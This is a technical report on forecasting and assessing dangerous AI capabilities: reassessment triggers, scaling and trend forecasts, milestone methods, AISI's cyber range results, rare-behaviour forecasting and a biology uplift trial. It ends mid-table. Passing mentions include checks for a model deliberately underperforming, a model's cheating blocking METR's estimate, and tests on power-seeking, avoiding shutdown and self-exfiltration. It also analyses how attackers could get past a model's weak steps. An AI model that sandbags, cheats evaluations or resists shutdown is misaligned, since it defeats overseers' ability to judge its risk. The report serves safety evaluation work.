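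A gain in the weakest skill matters most for dangerous capabilities. Suppose that an attack has five independent steps. Model A succeeds at four of them 90% of the time and at the fifth 10% of the time, so its average is 74% and its chance of completing the attack is 6.6%. Model B succeeds at the first four 80% of the time and at the fifth 40% of the time. Its average is lower, at 72%, but its chance of completing the attack is 16.4%, about two and a half times A's. B would fail the EU code's requirement that no score exceed A's if the developer has a benchmark for the fifth step.

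If a developer compares each model only with the one before it and allows a gain of 3 points each time, scores can rise by 30 points over ten releases without any model failing the comparison. The developer can prevent this by comparing every new model with the last one that had a full assessment, as Anthropic's rule for Opus 4.1 did. If the rule had used the previous release instead, three successive 3.9-fold increases in effective compute would not have triggered a full assessment, despite a total increase of about 59-fold.

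The EU code also seems to prevent such a chain. A reference model must have completed the full process unless it was on the market before July 2025, and a model that skipped parts of the process because it was similar to another model hasn't completed it. The appendix would be clearer if it stated explicitly that a similarly safe model can't become a reference for the next one.

A can also become more capable after its assessment, as people find better ways to use it. B might then match A's current abilities but exceed those the testers saw. The six-month condition in Anthropic's rule was therefore useful even when effective compute had barely changed.

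### Writing the rule down

A developer needs to decide in advance when a change is large enough to end the reliance on an earlier result. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a model policy for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the EU code. METR cautions that it doesn't necessarily represent its view of an ideal policy. It suggests lighter tests at points such as these:

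- each time effective compute doubles
- after each phase of post-training
- before new teams get access to the model
- before the model gets new tools or other abilities
- before the developer uses the model for significant internal work
- when the model shows new capabilities on benchmarks.

The hypothetical developer repeats the full assessment at least before it puts a model on the market, and again after any material change in the model's capabilities, propensities or circumstances of use, or in the assumptions behind the earlier verdict. The doubling rule requires testing more often than Anthropic's fourfold rule, since a fourfold increase is two doublings, but it requires only a light test, whereas Anthropic's rule required a full assessment.

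A compute trigger is easy to apply early, because a developer knows how much computing it has used before it knows what the model can do. But the trigger works only as well as computing predicts the dangerous ability, and a new tool doesn't set it off. These are good reasons to combine it with other triggers, as METR does. Anthropic's current rule may leave more to judgement. *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an unofficial summary, describes the rule's trigger as a model being "significantly more capable" than those in the previous Risk Report.

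METR's example restates the EU code's conditions for similarity almost word for word. METR (2025) revised the example in November, and some of the changes close gaps. In the August version, the developer *may* run lighter evaluations on a similarly safe model. In the November version, the developer *will* still run them, watch for unexpected capabilities, and fully assess any risk for which the model doesn't qualify as similarly safe. The developer also has to record each decision to treat a model as similarly safe, with its reasons and evidence, in its model report.

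The November version keeps the six months for cases when A loses its status as a reference. It adds a rule for cases when the comparison fails for another reason, such as B turning out to be more capable than the benchmarks suggested. The developer must then apply its full framework to B, and the example doesn't include a six-month grace period for doing so.

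## Predicting capability from scale, benchmarks and trends

Under Anthropic's fourfold rule and METR's doubling rule, training compute determines when a model needs another test. Researchers also use compute to predict a model's score, sometimes before the model exists. They make similar predictions from a model's scores on other benchmarks, or from the date alone. In each case, they fit a curve to results from tested models and use it to estimate the result for an untested one.

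Scale, benchmarks and trends can be used to predict how an AI system will perform. Anyone who uses such a prediction to support a capability claim has to allow for error in the prediction, as well as argue everything they would have to argue after a real test.

### From training compute

Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs during training. A score can't go below 0% or above 100%, so they usually fit an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line:

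score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* log *C* + *b*))

Here *C* is the compute, and researchers choose *a* and *b* to fit the models already tested. Under this formula, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by the same factor.

Suppose that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scores 10% and one trained with 10²⁵ scores 20%. The odds have risen from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, and the curve then predicts scores of 36% at 10²⁶ FLOP and 56% at 10²⁷. If the second model had scored 25%, the factor would be 3, and the predictions would be 50% and 75%. A difference of 5 points in one measurement therefore changes the predictions by 14 points at 10²⁶ and 19 at 10²⁷. Fitting the curve to more models reduces this problem, but there are never many models at the frontier.

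In an early test of the method in 2024, David Owen fitted compute to scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. He could predict aggregate performance but not performance on individual tasks, as Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) report in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. One would expect this if errors on single tasks partly cancel out in the average. The result seriously limits the method's use in safety decisions, which usually concern a few specific abilities.

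Raw compute can be a misleading measure of capability because developers often train a small model on more data than is efficient, so that it will be cheaper to run. Pimpale and colleagues therefore convert each model's compute to the least that could have produced an equally good model. They count only the main phase of training, leaving out later refinement and the compute a model uses while answering. Reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1, rely heavily on the latter.

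Pimpale and colleagues fitted a curve to earlier models and used it to predict how the best later ones would perform. The root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses, was 11.9 percentage points. Most frontier developers no longer publish their training compute, so an outside reviewer could check such a prediction only if the developer disclosed the compute used.

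### From other benchmarks

Two developers can spend the same compute and end up with models of very different ability. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, get around this by predicting a model's score on a hard task from its scores on ordinary ones. Their method, called observational scaling, has three steps:

1. Collect the scores of many models on standard benchmarks. They used 77 models from 21 families and eight benchmarks, covering subjects such as general knowledge, mathematics and programming.
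2. Reduce each model's scores to a few numbers. A statistical technique called principal component analysis finds the combinations of benchmarks on which the models differ most. The first combination, roughly a weighted average of all eight, explained nearly 80% of the variation between models, and the first three together explained about 97%.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve from those numbers to the score on the harder task.

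If *S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃ are a model's values on the three combinations, the prediction is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*β*₁*S*₁ + *β*₂*S*₂ + *β*₃*S*₃ + *α*))

Within each family of models, ability rises almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. Families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute, but the relationship between ability and performance on the harder task is the same for all of them. Researchers can therefore fit one curve to dozens of models, instead of only the three to five that a single family might offer.

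Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to 47 weaker models and used it to predict the results of 30 stronger ones. They included tasks, such as unscrambling words, on which models had seemed to jump from failure to success. A steep but smooth curve can look like a jump when there are only five models. Using more models, Ruan and colleagues could often predict where the rise would come, much more accurately than they could from compute.

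They also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 models released since, including Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions remained accurate. This is good evidence because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit those results.

The evidence about agents is thinner. Ruan and colleagues used weaker models to accurately predict how GPT-4 and Claude 2 would do on collections of agent tasks, but they held out only the top tenth of models to test the predictions. They used only basic prompting and simple scaffolds, so their results don't show whether the method can predict the capabilities that fine-tuning or a long, expensive run would bring out. If contamination has inflated a model's scores on the ordinary benchmarks, the prediction will also be too high.

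Observational scaling requires a finished model's scores on ordinary tests. A developer could use this method in place of a test that is expensive or dangerous to run. To predict the capabilities of next year's model, the developer would first have to forecast its scores on the ordinary tests.

### From what each question demands

A single benchmark score gives little idea of which questions a model will get right. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, try to predict success on individual questions. They use a language model with written rubrics to rate each question's demands from 0 to "5 or above" on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other minds.

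A system's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. In one example, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and is given a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the system's ability on that scale is 2. A reviewer can see the reason for this prediction and dispute it.

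For their main predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical classifier for each of 15 models. Its inputs were the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard it is to guess the answer. They used 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and tested the classifiers on questions they had left out:

| Questions left out of the fitting | Ranking accuracy (AUROC) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
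| Some questions from every task | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 |

AUROC is the chance that, in a pair of questions where the model gets one right and one wrong, the classifier gives the higher probability to the one it gets right. Random guessing would score 0.5. The calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual success rate. On an unfamiliar benchmark, the classifier ranks about one in four of these pairs in the wrong order, although its probabilities are still about right on average.

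A large language model fine-tuned to predict success did equally well on familiar tasks, scoring 0.84, but its score fell to 0.79 on new tasks and dropped sharply on new benchmarks. The demand ratings therefore seem to capture something that carries over to new material.

Prediction accuracy on new benchmarks fell most for reasoning models, by 0.05 to 0.11. Zhou and colleagues say accuracy declines outside familiar data because the 63 tasks leave many combinations of demands uncovered and few of the questions are hard enough to make the best models fail. Both gaps make dangerous capabilities harder to predict. A cyberattack combines many demands over a long interaction, and only a modest number of the benchmarks test how a model acts as an agent. The strongest model in the study, o1, already answered 84% of the questions correctly, so predictions about newer models would require even harder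 questions.

### From a trend over time

A trend over time requires only dates and past results. If a quantity doubles every *d* months and now stands at *H*₀, its value after *t* months is:

*H* = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

In January, METR (2026) estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, at 320 minutes. A forecast of the best models' time horizon a year later depends on which past results one uses to estimate *d*.

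METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, METR's results since late 2024 imply a doubling time of about four months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. METR's own estimate for the period since 2024 is 89 days.

| Doubling time | Horizon one year later | Time until the horizon reaches 40 hours |
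|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 17.5 hours | 20 months |
| 4 months | 43 hours | 12 months |
| 89 days | 92 hours | 8.5 months |

Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards for any model with a horizon of at least 40 hours, a full working week. Next year's models would be well below that threshold at the slowest growth rate, but above it at either of the others. The starting value matters much less than the growth rate. If the true horizon of Opus 4.5 were 20% lower, the last forecast would fall from 92 hours to 73, still far above the threshold.

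The estimated growth rate also depends on the tasks in the test. When METR updated its tasks in January 2026, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although no model had changed. The horizon estimates for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. After a year, the projected horizon would be 54 hours with a doubling time of 109 days and 92 hours with a doubling time of 89 days.

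A forecaster also has to choose how far back the trend should go. A longer period gives more data but may average over a change of pace. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the update, notes that METR's original report identified a possible acceleration in 2024 from only six data points. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. If it does, a forecast based on the most recent results would be too high.

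### How well forecasts have done

Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways to forecast benchmark scores. Each method used either compute or release date to predict the score, directly or through one of two general measures of ability. These measures were the first of the combinations used in observational scaling and Elo, a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer. They fitted each method to earlier models and tested it on the best later ones, using 38 models and six benchmarks.

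| Route to the benchmark score | Typical error starting from compute | Typical error starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Through Elo | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Through the first combination | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

Release date was a better predictor than compute whenever the forecast used a measure of ability as an intermediate step. The date may be a rough proxy for better algorithms and growing compute. Some test periods were as short as two months, so the errors may be larger for forecasts a year or more ahead.

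In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used release date and Elo to forecast what the best agents would score in January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, they predicted 54% with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best scaffolds. On the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, they predicted 55% and 66%, respectively.

Claude Opus 4.5 is a reasonable check on the higher software forecast. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% for the model, about 6 points below the forecast for January 2026. That is a fairly good result for a forecast made almost a year ahead, and the error is within the method's typical range. The forecast was too high, although Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they did not account for models that use more compute while answering.

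One possible reason is that the curve has a ceiling of 100%. If some of a benchmark's tests reject correct solutions, the real ceiling is lower, and the curve will overestimate scores near the top. The result of a check also depends on whose score is used. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), which compiles results up to July 2026, draws on both developers' own launch tables and an independent set of SWE-bench Verified runs.

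The largest uncertainty in the software forecast came from elicitation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the simple scaffold that Pimpale and colleagues built, and 62.2% with the best public scaffold. They expected models to reach 90% around March 2026 with the best scaffolds, but not until January 2028 with the simple one. A forecast that doesn't specify the elicitation could therefore be wrong by almost two years.

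AISI's forecasts for cybersecurity did worse. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, which raises the growth over a year from a factor of 2.8 to a factor of 5.9. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

The February estimate had looked stable because it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model was left out. This check shows that the estimate doesn't depend on any single past result, but it can't show whether the next model will continue the trend.

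AISI also can't tell exactly how far the two models exceeded the trend. The longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. Both models were limited to 2.5 million tokens per task, a limit AISI keeps low to make models comparable over time. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. AISI says its curve is not a prediction and that the evidence doesn't show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

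Progress between releases can also disrupt a trend. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's simulated industrial network, but the later version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. A conclusion that Mythos Preview in general could not complete the network would have been wrong within weeks or months, before a new model came out.

### METR's argument about models after GPT-5

METR relied on a trend in its 2025 assessment of GPT-5, which also covered models OpenAI hadn't built yet. It estimated that GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from rogue replication, in which a system copies itself and operates outside human control.

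METR looked ahead because a model can become dangerous before its public release, for example while the developer is using it internally. It said developers should ideally make this assessment themselves, before or during training, and adapt it to their training plans. METR described its own assessment as a first step. The assessment didn't cover misuse, biological weapons or GPT-5's alignment.

The argument depends on several assumptions:

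- The measurement of GPT-5 was sound. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" increased METR's confidence that the results weren't misleading. A review of GPT-5's reasoning by another AI system also helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.
- Capabilities continue to grow at about the same rate.
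- The new models are incremental. When METR assessed the later GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it specified that there were no "risk-critical" changes to the model's affordances, architecture or training incentives.

A developer can check the third assumption while planning a model, and can tell a reviewer if the plans change, but nobody can check the second until the model exists.

The first follow-up seemed to support METR. METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an interval from 75 to 350. It called this an on-trend improvement and judged the model low-risk for the same two dangers.

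But this was an easy test to pass. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out about three and a half months after GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Over that period, a doubling time of seven months would raise the horizon to about 3.2 hours, and one of 89 days would raise it to about 5.2 hours. Both are inside the interval, and so is the original 2 hours 17 minutes. The measured gain between the two models was 18%, whereas METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% when METR changed its tasks a few months later. The result is therefore compatible with METR's forecast, but also with other growth rates that lead to very different conclusions a year ahead.

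A trend argument also needs a reliable starting point. By June 2026, METR no longer had one for OpenAI's models because cheating had prevented it from making a robust estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had warned in 2025 that extending its approach would take considerable work as models rapidly became more capable.

### Using a forecast to plan a test

A forecast is more useful for deciding when to test than for deciding not to test at all. The time left before a trend reaches a threshold is:

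time left = *d* × log₂(threshold / current value)

If the time horizon starts at METR's central estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and doubles every seven months, it will reach the same illustrative threshold of 40 hours in 27 months. A cautious developer would instead start from the top of the interval, 350 minutes, and use the 89-day doubling time, which leaves about eight months. A full test in three months would still be in time even if capabilities grew twice as fast as that, but the same figures don't justify waiting a year.

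Developers can also use predictions to decide what to include in a test. *Scales++* (2025) uses demand ratings like those of Zhou and colleagues to choose a smaller set of evaluation questions. An evaluator could apply the same idea to a dangerous capability. Tasks that a model will almost certainly pass or fail provide little information, so the evaluator can run a few of them to check the prediction and devote most of the evaluation to tasks with uncertain outcomes.

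Predictions are weakest near a threshold, where an ordinary error can change the decision. Suppose a score of 50% would require safeguards and the typical error is 9.5 points, as it was for Pimpale and colleagues' forecasting method. Assume also that the errors are normally distributed and as likely to be too high as too low.

| Predicted score | Chance that the real score is 50% or more |
|---|---|
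| 45% | 30% |
| 35% | 5.7% |
| 25% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.08% |

In the earlier cost calculation, a developer with a good test available could skip both the test and the safeguards only if the chance of danger was below 0.26%, which requires a predicted score about 27 points below the threshold. In practice, the gap should be larger. Large prediction errors are probably more common than a normal distribution implies, as AISI's experience with two successive models suggests, and the benchmark score may not reflect the actual danger.

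If the predicted score is 35%, the developer should run the test. If it is 45% and the costs are the same, the chance of danger is high enough that the developer should add the safeguards without waiting for the result.

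## Inferring whole tasks from parts and real harm from proxies

When a task is too long, rare or dangerous to run in full, a developer can test its parts or something that resembles it. The developer then usually has to infer performance on the whole task from performance on its steps, and harm in the world from success in the test. Either inference can be wrong by a factor of ten or more even if every measurement is accurate.

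### Multiplying the steps

Suppose an attack has five steps and a model succeeds at each 70% of the time. If the steps are independent and the model gets one try at each, its chance of completing the attack is 0.7⁵, or 17%. If it can retry each failed step once, its chance at each step rises to 1 − 0.3², or 91%, and its chance of completing the attack rises to 62%. Two developers could therefore report 17% and 62% from the same test results if only the second assumed that the model could retry.

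The steps may not be independent either. A model that has misread the target network will tend to fail at several steps in the same run. At one extreme, it gets all five steps right in 70% of runs and none right in the rest, so it completes the attack 70% of the time. At the other extreme, every run contains at least one failure, so it never completes the attack. A 70% success rate on each step is therefore compatible with any completion rate from 0 to 70%. Testers can avoid this problem by measuring each step only in runs that have completed the earlier ones. The product of those rates equals the completion rate for the whole attack, provided the attack can't be done any other way.

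Developers sometimes argue that a system can't complete a dangerous task because it is bad at one necessary step. Suppose that a model succeeds at four steps 90% of the time and at the fifth only 5% of the time. Its chance of completing the task depends on what an attacker can do about the fifth step:

| At the weak step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| The model gets one try | 3.3% |
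| The model gets 10 independent tries | 26% |
| The model gets 20 independent tries | 42% |
| The attacker skips the step or does it personally | 66% |

The developer therefore has to show that nobody can get past the step by retrying it, skipping it or getting a human to do it. Retrying may be impossible because a failure locks an account or uses up a scarce material. It may also be useless because the model lacks some knowledge and fails in the same way each time, which testers can check by allowing retries. Shortcuts are harder to rule out, because the developer may not have thought of them all. Human help is harder still to rule out, because the attacker may be skilled at the step the model does badly.

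An attacker's chance of finishing a task also depends on how far each failure sets it back. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) compares two extremes. Under full reset, any failure sends the attacker back to the start, so it needs an unbroken run of successes. Under full retention, it keeps every step it has passed and repeats only the one it failed. Suppose a task has four steps, the attacker has a 1% chance of passing a step on each attempt, and it makes 100 attempts in total across the steps. Its chance of finishing is then about one in a million under full reset and 1.8% under full retention.

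The same difference affects what failed attempts can establish. If testers start an agent at each of four steps, ten times per step, and all 40 attempts fail, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues find that the failures show, at 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task for an attacker who makes up to 169 attempts under full reset. Under full retention, the same bound holds for only up to 10 attempts.

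Even these limits assume that the agent can't skip a step or take another route, and that it is never more likely to succeed at a step in real use than in the test, whatever has happened earlier in the attack. An agent that learns from its failures could break the second assumption, and the step tests can't show whether either one holds. A network attack is probably close to full retention if nobody is watching, because a failed exploit leaves the intruder in place. It is closer to full reset if a defender throws the intruder out.

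### Checking step estimates against full runs

Testing the steps of a task separately can help estimate a success rate that is too low to measure with full runs. If an agent succeeds at each of five steps 10% of the time, its chance of finishing the task is one in 100,000, and 100 full runs would almost certainly all fail. But 100 attempts at each step would produce about ten successes each, and the product of the five measured rates would usually have the right order of magnitude.

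Mary Phuong and colleagues proposed this "milestone method" in 2024, together with a second method, expert best-of-N, for tasks that an agent can't solve even with milestones. The agent generates several possible actions at each point, and a program ranks them by the probability the agent assigns to each. An expert picks the first action that seems likely to make progress. The further down the list the expert has to go, the lower the estimate of what the agent could do alone.

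Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tried both methods on ten tasks whose true success rate they could also measure. The tasks came mainly from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and involved running code and solving logic and mathematics problems. Each step depended on the one before, which should favour the milestone method. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o, or the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo on easier tasks. They ran the model 100 times on each full task and 100 times on each milestone, starting the milestone runs from points the model had reached in earlier successful runs.

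The milestone method worked well when a full run counted as a success only if the model gave the right answer at every milestone in order. The true success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% confidence interval for only one task. When only the final answer counted, as it usually would in real life, the estimates were consistently too low, and the true rate fell outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute the low estimates to successful routes that don't pass through the chosen milestones.

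The milestone method reduces variance, the random scatter in an estimate, but introduces bias, a consistent error in one direction. Running more tests narrows the confidence interval but doesn't reduce the bias, so the estimate can look more reliable than it is.

The expert method did worse. Its estimates correlated only weakly with the true rates and were too low for every task. The formula multiplies the estimate by 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)) each time the expert picks the action in position *i*, and this factor is never more than a half. If the expert picks the agent's first choice ten times in a row, the method puts the agent's chance of success at about 0.1%, even though the agent needed no help.

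Both methods tend to give estimates that are too low, so a low milestone estimate is poor evidence that a system is safe. A high estimate is useful evidence that the system is dangerous, but it is less trustworthy if testers start each step from a human-written solution, as Phuong and colleagues did, because the agent might not have reached such a good position on its own.

### A 32-step attack

AISI's simulated corporate network, called The Last Ones, is a more realistic case. The agent has to steal data from a protected internal database, which involves exploring the network, stealing login details, moving between machines and reverse-engineering software. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* says the task's 32 steps are grouped into nine milestones, which testers use to score partial progress.

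AISI reported ten attempts each for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the first version of Mythos Preview in April 2026. AISI later added results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. The last column of the table shows what success rate per step would produce these results if all 32 steps were independent and equally hard:

| Model | Runs finished | Implied success rate per step |
|---|---|---|
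| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | below 95.9% (95% upper limit) |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 96.3% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 98.4% |

A model can retry within a run, so success at a step here means getting past it eventually.

A model that finishes a task in 60% of runs succeeds only about two percentage points more often at each step than one that finishes it in 30%. If testers measured the steps separately and were wrong by one point in the same direction at every step, they would estimate a true completion rate of 30% as 21% or 42%. A 30% completion rate corresponds to a success rate of 96.3% per step, which would take almost 1,400 attempts to measure to within a point. That many attempts would reduce chance error but would not correct for starting the model from unrealistically good positions.

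Using separate exercises in place of the steps could produce a much larger error. Mythos Preview succeeded at AISI's isolated expert-level exercises 73% of the time. If every step in the network were as hard for it as those exercises, multiplying the success rates would give it about a one in 24,000 chance of finishing. A developer who made this calculation in good faith would have concluded that the attack was practically impossible. But most of the steps are presumably easier than those exercises, and the model could retry them.

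The steps probably aren't equally hard. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. If all the steps were equally hard and each run ended at the first failure, that average would imply a success rate of about 95.3% per step, and the model would finish about two runs in ten. It finished none, which would happen by chance about 9% of the time. This is only weak evidence against equal difficulty, but it is what we would expect if a few hard steps stop most runs. If so, a small improvement at those steps could turn a model that never finishes into one that often does.

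Ten runs of the full task also give an imprecise estimate, since three successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. Testers can state this uncertainty and reduce it with more runs, but more tests of the separate steps won't show whether multiplying their success rates was valid.

To extend the result to a network with active defenders, a developer would again have to argue from the parts of the task, estimating which steps the defenders would make harder and how much progress the attacker would lose after a failure.

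### Forecasting rare behaviour

If testers send 1,000 requests and none gets a harmful answer, the 95% upper limit is still about 300 harmful answers in 100,000 requests.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from such a test by measuring how close each request came to succeeding. A language model's answers vary, so a request that it almost always refuses may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. They call this chance the request's elicitation probability. Much of the risk usually comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and the method predicts how high those will be in a larger set:

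1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each request in the test, either by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular answer.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least that high.
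4. Extend the line to the share that matters. For a deployment with 100,000 requests, this is the top one in 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks toward zero by the same factor whenever the number of requests grows tenfold.

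For example, suppose that the top request in 100 has a 10⁻⁴ probability of getting a harmful answer, and the top request in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻³. With ten times as many requests, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it shrinks by a quarter with each of the next two tenfold increases, it falls to about 1.7, so the top request in 100,000 should get a harmful answer about 2% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the top request in 1,000.

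To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They compared forecasts made from small samples of these requests with the results for much larger samples. As a baseline, they used a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

| Forecast | Typical error, extreme-value method | Typical error, bell curve |
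|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests | a factor of 50 | a factor of 250 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer in up to 500,000 requests, forecast from 1,000 | a factor of 20 | a factor of about 300 |

The forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell-curve forecast. Errors by a large factor were mostly on tiny probabilities, so the first forecast's average absolute errors were below two percentage points.

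Most of these tests measured the chance that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled complete answers and checked them for a keyword. The typical error fell to a factor of about 1.5, and the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the best request would succeed more than half the time.

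The researchers also applied the method to multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own weights elsewhere, giving the model instructions for different jobs. When none of the instructions in the small sample led the model to prefer the harmful option, the forecast of its highest probability of choosing that option was off by an average of 14 percentage points. They caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour in open-ended situations.

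A developer could use the method to show that a small test makes a model look safer than it is, or to decide which requests need better safeguards. Using it to prove that a large service will be safe is riskier. The line is fitted to ten points, and the longest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in requests, while a popular service may receive billions. The method also assumes that real requests resemble those in the test, so it doesn't cover attackers who study the model's refusals and adapt.

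### From biology benchmarks to the laboratory

Developers often use proxy tasks to estimate real harm, because a harmful answer does harm only if someone manages to use it. But a proxy supports claims only about the abilities it tests. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used language models to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the capabilities and propensities in the EU code. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned a tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. They found no questions about evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. These abilities may be tested elsewhere, since the study left out coding benchmarks and developers have more specialised tests for some of them. But a developer can't use scores on these six benchmarks as direct evidence about loss of control.

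Biology has more relevant benchmarks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2025, leading models were outperforming experts on tests of biological knowledge, protocol development and troubleshooting. Those tests are all done on a computer, but someone trying to make a virus has to handle cells and equipment.

Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial to find out whether the models' knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. Of the 153 participants, all with little laboratory experience, 77 could use the internet and leading language models, and 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to find their own methods and choose their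 own materials, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people (5.2%) did this with the models and five (6.6%) without them. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly on growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. None of these differences was statistically significant in the full group.

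Nine successes are too few to show that the models made no difference. Because so few people succeeded with the internet alone, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results from all five tasks in an analysis they added afterwards. They estimated that the models would make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. People with the models also tended to get further through each task, even when they didn't finish.

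The results are compatible with the models slightly reducing people's chances of success or more than doubling them. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a beginner will work like an expert when using a model that outperforms experts on a benchmark.

The participants' behaviour suggests some reasons for the gap. Beginners may not know what to ask and may not recognise a wrong answer, whereas experts write benchmark questions in precise technical terms. The models often gave incorrect sequences and materials for the DNA task. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching.

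The trial gives only limited evidence about later models. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3; GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available only in the last weeks. Later models may make fewer mistakes, and users may get better at working with them. Hong and colleagues mention newer specialised biology tools and warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. The upper limit of 2.62 applies to the models and beginners in the trial, over eight weeks and without special software.

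The work in the trial may also have been easier than in a real project, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the tasks into one continuous process. A developer therefore can't assume that the trial underestimates the danger.

A developer who cites the trial to argue that a new model gives little help is making a similarity argument. Similar benchmark scores wouldn't be enough to support it, since benchmarks were a poor guide to laboratory success in the trial. The developer would have to show that the new model still has the problems that held participants back, such as errors in sequences and materials. If it no longer has them, the trial's result is weak evidence that the new model gives little help.

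### A risk model and its guesses

Even a perfect laboratory trial wouldn't give the probability of an actual attack. For that, a developer needs a quantitative risk model, which multiplies a test result by estimates of everything else that has to happen. The following simplified model starts from a score of 3 in 10 on a simulated network such as AISI's and estimates the chance of at least one severe attack in a year. All the inputs except the score are invented for illustration:

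| Input | Central value | Plausible range | Source | Yearly chance of a severe attack over that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks a year that use the model | 50 | 20 to 150 | Expert guess | 0.6% to 4.4% |
| Share of targets as weakly defended as the simulation | 10% | 5% to 20% | Expert guess | 0.7% to 3.0% |
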